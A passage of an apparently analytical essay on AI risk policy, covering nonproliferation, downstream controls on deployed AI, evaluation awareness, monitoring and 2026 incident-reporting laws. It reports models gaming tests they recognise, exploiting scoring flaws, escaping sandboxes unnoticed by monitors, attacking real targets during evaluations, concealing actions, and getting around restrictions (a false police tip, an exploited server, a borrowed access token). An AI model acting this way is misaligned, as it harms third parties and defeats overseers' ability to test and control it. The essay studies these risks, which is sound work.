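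Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names the same five, with xAI now part of SpaceX. It also counts the leading Chinese labs as frontier developers, because their models compete globally even though the labs have less computing power. Adding the six Chinese firms that Epoch AI regards as leaders would bring the total to eleven, a generous count because not all of them can match the best models. The true number is closer to the ten in the table than to the three or the fifty.

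The number of developers could fall. OpenAI and probably Anthropic have been roughly quadrupling their computing power each year, while the world's total triples. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with a fifth of the total and keep outgrowing it at that rate would double their share in about two and a half years. Anthropic has already rented a whole data centre from xAI, one of its competitors.

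Meanwhile, it takes less and less computing power to match a recent leading model. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well on Epoch AI's capability index. So the number of companies advancing the frontier could shrink while many more people become able to build or modify a model as good as the previous year's best.

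The gap in computing power between the United States and China is much larger than the gap between their models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the national gap. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total at the end of 2025.

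This shortage limits how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many copies of a model they can operate. Once they publish a model, the shortage no longer limits its use, because anyone, including Americans, can run it on their own chips. The open-weight models that led these cyber tests all came from China, so China is doing more than the United States to increase the number of people who can modify a strong model, despite having far less computing power.

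### The dispute over nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies try to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls on chips, licences for developers or a ban on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits are impossible to enforce for long. Many organisations already share their code, data and training methods, and training keeps getting cheaper. Criminals can ignore a licence, and inspectors would have to watch more and more data centres as smaller ones became powerful enough to train such AI.

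Narayanan and Kapoor also think the restrictions would do harm. A few companies would control the market, and only their employees would have the access that some safety research needs. If somebody then leaked a model's parameters, a society that had relied on secrecy would be badly prepared. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the things an attacker or a faulty system could damage, so that people can recover when something goes wrong.

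They concede, however, that nonproliferation would be appealing and possibly necessary if AI became a superintelligence, because governments could watch a handful of developers. They also accept that open releases might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend supporting open releases cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) favour nonproliferation mainly to keep AI that can hack or design viruses away from terrorists and small rogue states. Governments would track AI chips much as they track uranium, and protect the parameters of the most advanced models from theft. Their strategy relies more on deterrence to stop a major power from losing control of its AI or using it to dominate everyone else. Rival states would threaten to sabotage that power's AI project, if necessary by attacking its data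 centres.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides worry about different dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about an economy that depends on a few companies' models. Keeping parameters secret wouldn't fix that dependence and could help create it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about what one capable model could do in the wrong hands, even if few people use AI. Competition between suppliers wouldn't stop a terrorist with such a model, or an escaped system like Sable. Neither proposal is aimed mainly at Carlsmith's careless developer, which may be a respectable company with a licence and good security.

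They do disagree directly about terrorism. Narayanan and Kapoor say that existing defences, such as controls on dangerous biological materials, will also work against terrorists who use AI, and that automated searches for software flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers. Recent evidence on the second claim is mixed. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But in October, Epoch AI found that the newer GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

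Restricting the best models could still allow time to build resilience. The AI Security Institute describes the lag as a chance for defenders to prepare with the strongest closed models before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses a tiered policy that would let developers publish models up to some level of capability but require them to protect the most advanced ones. The level would need regular revision. Epoch AI expects many models to pass any fixed threshold of training compute, so a rule that covers five developers today could eventually cover hundreds.

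Banning the use of a model doesn't necessarily prevent its spread among developers. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), news in July 2026 that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models prompted an industry letter and a joint statement within days. Such restrictions could reduce the number of Americans who use or modify these models, but they wouldn't remove the copies people elsewhere have already downloaded. *Sovereign by necessity?* advises countries that fear losing access to keep the parameters and the means to run them.

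*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) combines parts of both positions. It argues that closing access to open-weight models would push their use into places that are harder to govern, because people can copy parameters instantly, as they can encryption software. It proposes regulating the hardware instead, because governments can find and inspect it. This resembles the chip tracking that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, and it works best while powerful AI needs large data centres. If Byrnes is right that a future system could run on very little hardware, restricting the number of developers would matter most but also be hardest, because inspectors would have almost nothing to find and rival states would have no obvious target to sabotage.

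## The argument that misalignment is controlled where AI is put to use

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation partly because they think safety depends more on how people use AI than on who can build it. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people can prevent a catastrophe, even if some AI is misaligned, by controlling how much power it gets. Their argument has five steps:

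1. Capability is not power. Power is the ability to change one's environment, and a very capable AI has little of it if nobody gives it money, machines or authority.
2. Organisations hand over power gradually, starting with tasks where mistakes are cheap.
3. A system has to do minor tasks reliably before anyone trusts it with major ones, so a dangerous system will usually fail early.
4. Audits, limits on access and fail-safes catch the faults that remain.
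5. The main defences against misalignment therefore lie downstream of the model, in the organisations that use it and the infrastructure it might damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor are answering an older thought experiment, in which an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do it. They argue that nobody would put an AI in charge of anything important if it couldn't be trusted with a simple errand. Their example is a robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible". If it took this too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

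Proponents of this argument don't want a human to approve every action, because the human would soon approve everything without looking, or a less careful competitor would win the business. They prefer methods that engineers already use, such as "least privilege", which gives a program only the access it needs for its task. A hospital could let an AI move appointments but not order drugs, keep a record so that staff could undo any change, and have the system stop automatically if it cancelled more than fifty appointments in an hour. These limits would work whether the AI was misaligned or just bad at scheduling.

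The last step comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's discussion of misuse. They would rely on email filters to stop fraud, because a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. They expect the same kinds of defence to work against misaligned AI. The comparison is imperfect because a misaligned model, unlike the fraudster's, might have full information about what it was doing and try to get around the filter.

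### Speculative risks and deceptive AI

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but its course already determined whether it would hit, and they resolved the uncertainty with further measurements. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it depends on events that nobody can measure yet.

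A speculative risk can still deserve attention, as the asteroid did. Part of the risk from misalignment is also speculative in their sense, since researchers might discover whether a particular way of training AI produces systems that seek power. But whether some company will deploy such a system depends on many decisions that nobody has made yet, so that part of the risk is more like the risk of war. Misalignment is also harder to measure than an asteroid's course, because an AI may behave differently when people test it.

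A deceptive AI might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can look inside a model and use other AI to detect its lies, and downstream defences can limit the damage from any deception that goes undetected.

Carlsmith cites an early example of this sort of engineering. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so his program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to replicate faster only some of the time, so that some of them passed. The organisms were far too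 simple to intend anything, but selecting for those that passed the test was enough to produce the behaviour. Ofria could see what had happened because he could compare the organisms inside and outside the test, which would be much harder with a system that understood what he was looking for.

### Why a company might deploy a misaligned system

Carlsmith agrees with much of this. He doesn't expect companies to deploy obviously misbehaving systems on purpose. If engineers couldn't stop planes from crashing, he says, we would expect people to stop flying, not to keep dying in crashes. If cleaning robots killed people's cats, companies would have trouble making money from the robots. He also notes that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

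He worries about systems that are "superficially attractive to deploy" because they are useful and behave well in tests, but that would seek power in some situations they haven't yet met. A more sophisticated paperclip robot would queue and pay, but it could do so either because it respected the law or because it had worked out that its owners switch off robots that steal. The owners couldn't tell which from the paperclips and the receipt, which would be the same in both cases.

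In Carlsmith's analysis, the decision to deploy depends on what the decision-makers believe about the system and which costs and benefits they care about. Their beliefs depend on how hard they have looked for problems, how closely the tests resemble real use, and whether the system has manipulated the tests. The benefits include profit, prestige, power and cures for diseases. Even a misaligned system can provide some of these, because it may do useful work for years before it causes trouble.

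Suppose a company expects to make $5 billion from a system and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will seek power. If it does, the company will lose $100 billion and everyone else will lose $10 trillion. The company's expected loss is $1 billion, so deployment looks profitable, although the expected loss to everyone else is $100 billion. If the company thought the chance was 10 per cent, its own expected loss would be $10 billion and it would hold the system back. A misleading test result could change its decision, and so could a law that made it pay for more of the harm to others. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that kind of law to deal with careless companies.

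Competition discourages caution. If a rival is about to deploy a similar system, a company that waits gives up its profit, and the public may face much the same danger anyway. Carlsmith describes how one company's decision to take more risk can push the others to do the same or drop out.

He also imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. At first the scientists keep them in a laboratory. Then a pandemic creates strong pressure to use them, and politicians who refuse their help lose to politicians who accept it. Sensible organisations could extend their trust one step at a time, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and still hand over too much control because every step had gone well.

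Carlsmith thinks a bad deployment would not necessarily end in disaster, because people might notice and stop the system in time. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

### California takes Waymo off the freeway

Self-driving cars are probably the best current example of organisations granting power in stages. Carlsmith expected them to be quite safe by the time they were in widespread use. Waymo tests its cars first on closed courses and then, in phases, on public roads (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). It had allowed them onto freeways in only five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

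On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco (date from Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles decided the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from freeways from 11 November. The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and deployment (MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zone and there were no collisions. It also paused freeway rides in other states, where the order doesn't apply.

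This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fairly well. The regulator withdrew one privilege without needing to know what was wrong with the software, and the company could still operate on ordinary streets. But the earlier stages had not caught the problem, and the department acted partly because Waymo's corrections hadn't stopped its cars from entering construction zones. This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in the state, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

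The cars' mistakes were also easy to see, and another driver filmed one of them. In Carlsmith's terms, the mistakes look like failures of competence. A misaligned AI that was trying to keep its permit would have been especially careful around the police.

Tests can mislead people even without deception. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the company Epic, that seemed accurate when Epic tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain why hospitals adopt AI slowly, but it also supports their recommendation to monitor systems closely after they pass their tests.

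### Models that recognise tests

Suppose a company begins with a 10 per cent suspicion that a system is misaligned, and tries it in ten minor roles. If each role has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a misaligned system, only about 3 per cent of misaligned systems will get through all ten. After ten successes, the company's suspicion should fall to about 0.3 per cent. But if a misaligned system behaves well whenever it expects misbehaviour to be caught, it will succeed in all ten roles, just as an aligned one would. The company should then be as suspicious as it was at the start, even if it adds another ten minor roles.

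Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Testers therefore had few chances to see what the model would do when the possibility hadn't occurred to it. The figure doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, because a model may suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

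Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether its awareness of being tested had influenced a specific choice. It had in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In it, cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse. The complaint is fair, because a safety team needs to know this to decide how far to trust the audit.

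In a small experiment, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) measured the effect more directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* describes giving models a programming task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

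Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of peralice's other traps. But it did exploit scoring flaws in a standard programming task that peralice hadn't designed as a trap. If that pattern holds more widely, good behaviour in obvious tests will be weak evidence of good behaviour at work. In that case, the paperclip robot would pass its trial at the shop and misbehave in a setting that looked less like a trial.

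Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. The Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity evaluation was Mythos 5. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

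This finding supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in one way, because the misbehaviour was found during testing, when people could still act on it. But nobody had given Mythos 5 any authority over the people it attacked. It was capable enough to attack them using the internet access that its testers normally provided at the time.

### Monitoring AI while it works

If tests can't establish that a model is safe, safety depends more on the defences around the model once it is in use. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

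In one of their experiments, they told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only the models' actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives the results for the weakest sandbox. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, refused to try in 64 per cent of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs.

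The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. That suggests building sandboxes that are hard to leave without doing something complicated, a practical remedy of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Reading the model's reasoning may help less than it used to, because a monitor can't read a plan that the model never writes down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best.

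### Who could refuse in each scenario

The argument works only if somebody can refuse to give an AI more power, and has a good enough reason to do it.

| Scenario | Who could refuse | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursues poor measures across the economy | Firms, police forces and regulators | The results look good, and AI does the checking |
| Gradual disempowerment | Employers, governments and voters | Each system works as intended |
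| A chatbot learns to please its users | The company, before each update | Users like the new version |
| Sable escapes | Galvanic, before or during the training run | It trusts its safeguards, and Sable leaves without permission |
| *AI 2027* | The Oversight Committee, then senior officials | They fear losing to China |
| AI earns money and authority | Whoever sets its budget | It has always behaved well |
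| AI steals money and computing power | Nobody, since it doesn't ask | |
| One careless developer among many | That developer | It underestimates the danger |

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing for Christiano's automated economy and for an AI that earns its budget, because both require people to keep agreeing over several years. Even in these cases, the argument holds only if those people can tell that something is wrong. Gradual disempowerment is largely outside the argument, since there is no misbehaving system for an audit to find. *AI 2027* is also partly outside it, because they leave out military AI.

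Persuasion could also weaken a refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasonably point out that participants in existing experiments stand to lose very little, such as a £20 bonus, so the results are weak evidence about dangerous requests. But in Carlsmith's account, deploying the system is often in the company's own interest and most of the harm falls on other people, so the AI wouldn't have to persuade anyone to act against their own interests.

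Sable is the hardest case for the argument. It uses its capabilities to gain power without anyone's permission, so the only downstream defences are those of the people whose computers it attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an AI that escapes from an obscure company and copies itself, and they would rely on better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure to contain it. Those defences would help, but they would have to stop an AI that nobody had approved for use.

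An AI company is the first organisation to use its own model, so it could apply the staged approach to itself. Anthropic already has a review process before it deploys a model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders should be involved at that stage too. Apollo says that testing only the finished model could not have caught incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. These are ordinary audits and access controls, much like those Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but they would have to start long before the model has any customers.

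### Replies to critics

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position later in 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They said that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. They also said that a reader could accept either this claim or their better-known one about slow economic change without accepting the other. For example, businesses might adopt AI quickly and still control it well.

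Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to the original essay. He disagreed mainly about AI that improves itself, which Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed. They answered that the important limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't overcome them by improving itself. A smarter model would still need somebody to give it a bank account or a factory. This is a good answer if the AI depends on permission, but an AI that got better at breaking into computers would need less permission.

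They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it repeatedly improves itself or its successors. Like their 2026 concession about dangers during development, this admission concerns the period when a model is still inside the company that made it. At that stage, the people who decide how much access to give the AI also gain the most from faster research, and no customer, insurer or licensing authority has to agree.

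## Whether slow adoption hides the warning signs

Customers often find faults that a company's own tests miss. OpenAI, for example, released an update to GPT-4o to the public in April 2025 and only then recognised how excessively it flattered people. If AI keeps getting more capable while few people use it, fewer failures will happen in public before some system becomes dangerous, so people may get less warning.

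Slow adoption is more likely to hide the warning signs in capability-triggered scenarios than in adoption-dependent ones. Christiano's automated economy becomes dangerous only as institutions come to rely on AI, so they gain experience of AI's failures as the danger grows. A system like Sable could become dangerous before anyone outside its developer had any experience with it.

### How often a rare fault would appear

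Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million uses. In a million uses, the expected number of faults is 0.1, so there is about a 90 per cent chance that nobody sees one. In 10 billion uses, the expected number is 1,000.

A short record without failures is weak evidence that a system is safe. If each use independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of no failures in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3, so after *n* uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

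| Uses | Expected failures at one in 10 million | Chance of at least one | Upper bound on the rate if there were none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 100 million | 10 | Over 99.9% | 1 in 33 million |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1 in 3.3 billion |

A million uses without a failure can't rule out a rate of one in 330,000, which would produce about 30,000 failures in 10 billion uses. To show that the rate was below one in 10 million, a company would need about 30 million uses without a failure.

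Slow adoption could eventually provide enough uses to reveal a rare fault, but companies replace their models often, and evidence about an old model may not apply to a new one. If a fault appears on average once in 10 million uses, a model used 100,000 times a day for 120 days would show it about once before being replaced. At 100 million uses a day, the fault would appear about 1,200 times.

All these figures assume that somebody notices every failure. If users noticed and reported only one failure in a hundred, 10 billion uses would produce about ten reports. A company that caught every failure would learn of just as many from 100 million uses, so careful monitoring can make up for much lower usage.

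### The false murder tip and other incidents at Anthropic

Some failures have already come to light without customer involvement. Anthropic's October 2026 report covers unintended actions by Claude models during evaluations and internal use. In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip.

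According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote in the tip that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it (Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026)). The police first heard of the tip when the company contacted them in early October, and then found it in their records, marked as spam (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew anything was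 wrong.

Haiku 4.5's tip shows that a company's own testing can produce a failure that affects the outside world, and that the people affected may not notice. Having more customers wouldn't necessarily have revealed the tip any sooner. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, though, so the tip isn't an example of an unreleased model misbehaving.

The other cases involved stronger models. Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's website for a scientific analysis but couldn't reach it. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

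Anthropic considers these incidents much less severe than the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. It describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. In the police case, it thinks Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. Even if Anthropic is right, the cases are useful warnings, because a more capable model with the same habit could get around more important restrictions.

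### Testing in place of public use

A company can also gain a lot of experience with a model without having customers. If it ran 200,000 copies, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, and each copy completed 50 tasks a day, the company would use the model 10 million times a day. A fault that occurred once in 10 million uses would then appear about once a day, provided it could arise in the kind of work the company does.

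Someone would still have to find the warning signs. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three break-ins. The search missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering material for METR. That set included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, but found no other cases as severe.

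Four incidents in 481 million transcripts would be about one in 120 million. But that rate is a poor guide to how the models would behave when they could do harm, because the search deliberately covered many tests that may have offered no such opportunity. Mythos 5 had internet access in the UK AI Security Institute's test, and it took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The two figures cover different models and different kinds of action, so they aren't directly comparable, but a few dozen runs that give a model the opportunity to do harm can evidently reveal more than millions of transcripts that don't.

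Testers can deliberately create situations that might tempt a model to misbehave. If such a situation raised the failure rate from one in 10 million to one in 1,000, then 10,000 test runs would produce about ten failures, the same number expected from 100 million ordinary uses.

Testing works best for faults that testers have thought of. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, describes monitors that searched recent tests for models escaping from their sandboxes or exploiting gaps in the sandboxes. Haiku's false tip didn't involve an escape, because the test had sent it to real websites on purpose. Public use exposes a model to situations that no tester would have thought to set up. It also lasts long enough to reveal slow harms, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

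### More time to study each failure

Slow adoption makes it easier for a company to stop a model, because fewer people depend on it. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. If thousands of hospitals had been using the same model to plan operations, stopping it that quickly might have done more harm than the fault. Investigators can also give each incident more attention if they have ten to examine rather than ten thousand.

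But this extra time helps only if it comes before a dangerous system does. Suppose such a system will arrive in three years. With fast adoption, the first serious public failure might occur after six months, leaving two and a half years to respond. With slow adoption, it might occur after two years, leaving one. Slow adoption would then have to delay the dangerous system by a year and a half to make up the difference. It might do so by leaving companies with less money for training, but not if investors or governments kept funding it.

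Carlsmith, who calls warning signs "warning shots", would prefer them to happen early, other things being equal, because weaker systems are easier to control and researchers would have more time to work on the problem. He doesn't think they have to happen in public, and he expects researchers to put a lot of effort into provoking them in contained environments.

### A system that waits for a good opportunity

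The 3/*n* rule assumes that future uses will resemble past ones. That assumption fails if a system chooses when to misbehave. Suppose it would try to seize power only if it thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of success, and ordinary use never gave it more than a 1 per cent chance. It would make no attempt in a million uses or in 10 billion. The rule would give a much lower upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour after 10 billion uses, but people would be no safer.

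Carlsmith says such a system might behave well long after deployment, until something changed its incentives, much as the shock does in Christiano's story. Testers could try to simulate a good opportunity to misbehave, but the system might recognise the test.

Wider use would still help reveal warning signs if the system sometimes misjudged its chances. Even at one mistake per billion uses, 10 billion uses would produce about ten failed attempts. Weaker systems should make more of these mistakes because they are worse at predicting what people will detect. Warnings would therefore be most common after systems became sophisticated enough to seek power but before they could reliably tell when they would get away with it.

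Carlsmith warns that this period could be very short, or might never happen. Understanding why power is useful may require almost the same abilities as understanding how to avoid getting caught. If there is such a period, narrow use during it would be especially harmful, because people would miss the failures most likely to alert them. After it, people might learn nothing more from widespread adoption, which would give the system a better starting position.

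### Restricted release of the Mythos models

The strongest models have sometimes been in heavy use before the public could try them. In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model. Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, and certain customers had access to a limited research preview, but it wasn't generally available. Anyone who judged AI capabilities from generally available products would have underestimated them.

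This restriction didn't prevent warning signs. Anthropic had observed that Mythos Preview would take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had, in rare cases, concealed what they were doing. But the restriction left Anthropic and a small group of customers in the best position to notice such signs, and everyone else had to rely largely on what they chose to publish.

A later public release may not fully close the gap in evidence. Anthropic adds cybersecurity safeguards to general-release models such as Fable 5, but turned them off for the British test of Mythos 5. Even a very large number of harmless public uses with safeguards on would be weak evidence of how a model behaves without them.

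### Carlsmith on whether people would respond

Carlsmith included warning signs in his 2021 estimate of the risk. He supposed that companies could build advanced AI that makes plans and understands the value of power, that they had strong incentives to build it, and that safe versions were much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive. On those assumptions, he gave a 65 per cent chance that deployed systems would seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas.

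The other 35 per cent came partly from his expectation of "a good number of warning shots" before failures that large. The damage would occur only if people saw those warnings and failed to respond adequately. He also thought the systems might have limited abilities or short-term goals, and that companies would have strong reasons to avoid such expensive mistakes.

If narrow use hid the warnings and raised Carlsmith's 65 per cent figure to 80, with his other numbers unchanged, his overall estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2070 would rise from about 5.1 to 6.3 per cent. This probably understates the effect, since people with fewer warnings would also be less prepared to stop the damage from growing. But it shows that his estimate didn't depend heavily on warnings.

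He gives three reasons for this. First, people may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, or may correct a system's behaviour without changing its aims. Punishing a model for lying, for example, might teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. Second, more capable systems may produce fewer warnings because they are better at avoiding detection, which could make an old problem look solved. Third, even if careful developers understand the danger, less careful ones may carry on.

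Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began discussing it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than 30 years later, the problem was still getting worse. He acknowledges that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause, which should make people quicker to act.

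Companies did respond much faster to the incidents of 2026. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The UK AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also built tools that blocked all the cases in its October report when tested on them, but that is weaker evidence that the tools would block a new kind of failure. These measures also required fairly little sacrifice, because the companies could keep developing stronger models. The climate comparison is about warnings that call for a major sacrifice, and these incidents haven't yet tested whether AI companies would make one.

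### Duties to report internal use

When few outsiders use a model, the public may depend on the law to find out about the model's failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in explicitly covering internal use. According to a California Legislature analysis, large developers of the most advanced models must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

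The companies submit these summaries confidentially. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and the statute, as published by CounselStack, requires them to state whether it was associated with internal use. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report on these incidents, using only anonymised and aggregated information.

This gives the state some information about models the public can't use, but it may be out of date. At the rate METR measured, the length of software tasks that models can complete would grow by almost 80 per cent in the three months between summaries. The state also learns only what companies find when they assess themselves. A small team like the one Byrnes imagines, with little computing power and no product, might not have to report anything.

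SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. It counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Scott Wiener, who wrote it, called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

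New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but its duties apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

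For now, outsiders often learn about these failures because a company chooses to disclose them. Anthropic disclosed its October cases voluntarily. During a security test in May 2026, Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Google says the model stopped each time. Bot Mutiny reports that Google didn't disclose the incidents until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Shorter deadlines could get companies to report known failures sooner, but they wouldn't have helped during the ten weeks when Anthropic didn't know about the false murder tip.

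## How slow adoption changes the likelihood of each scenario

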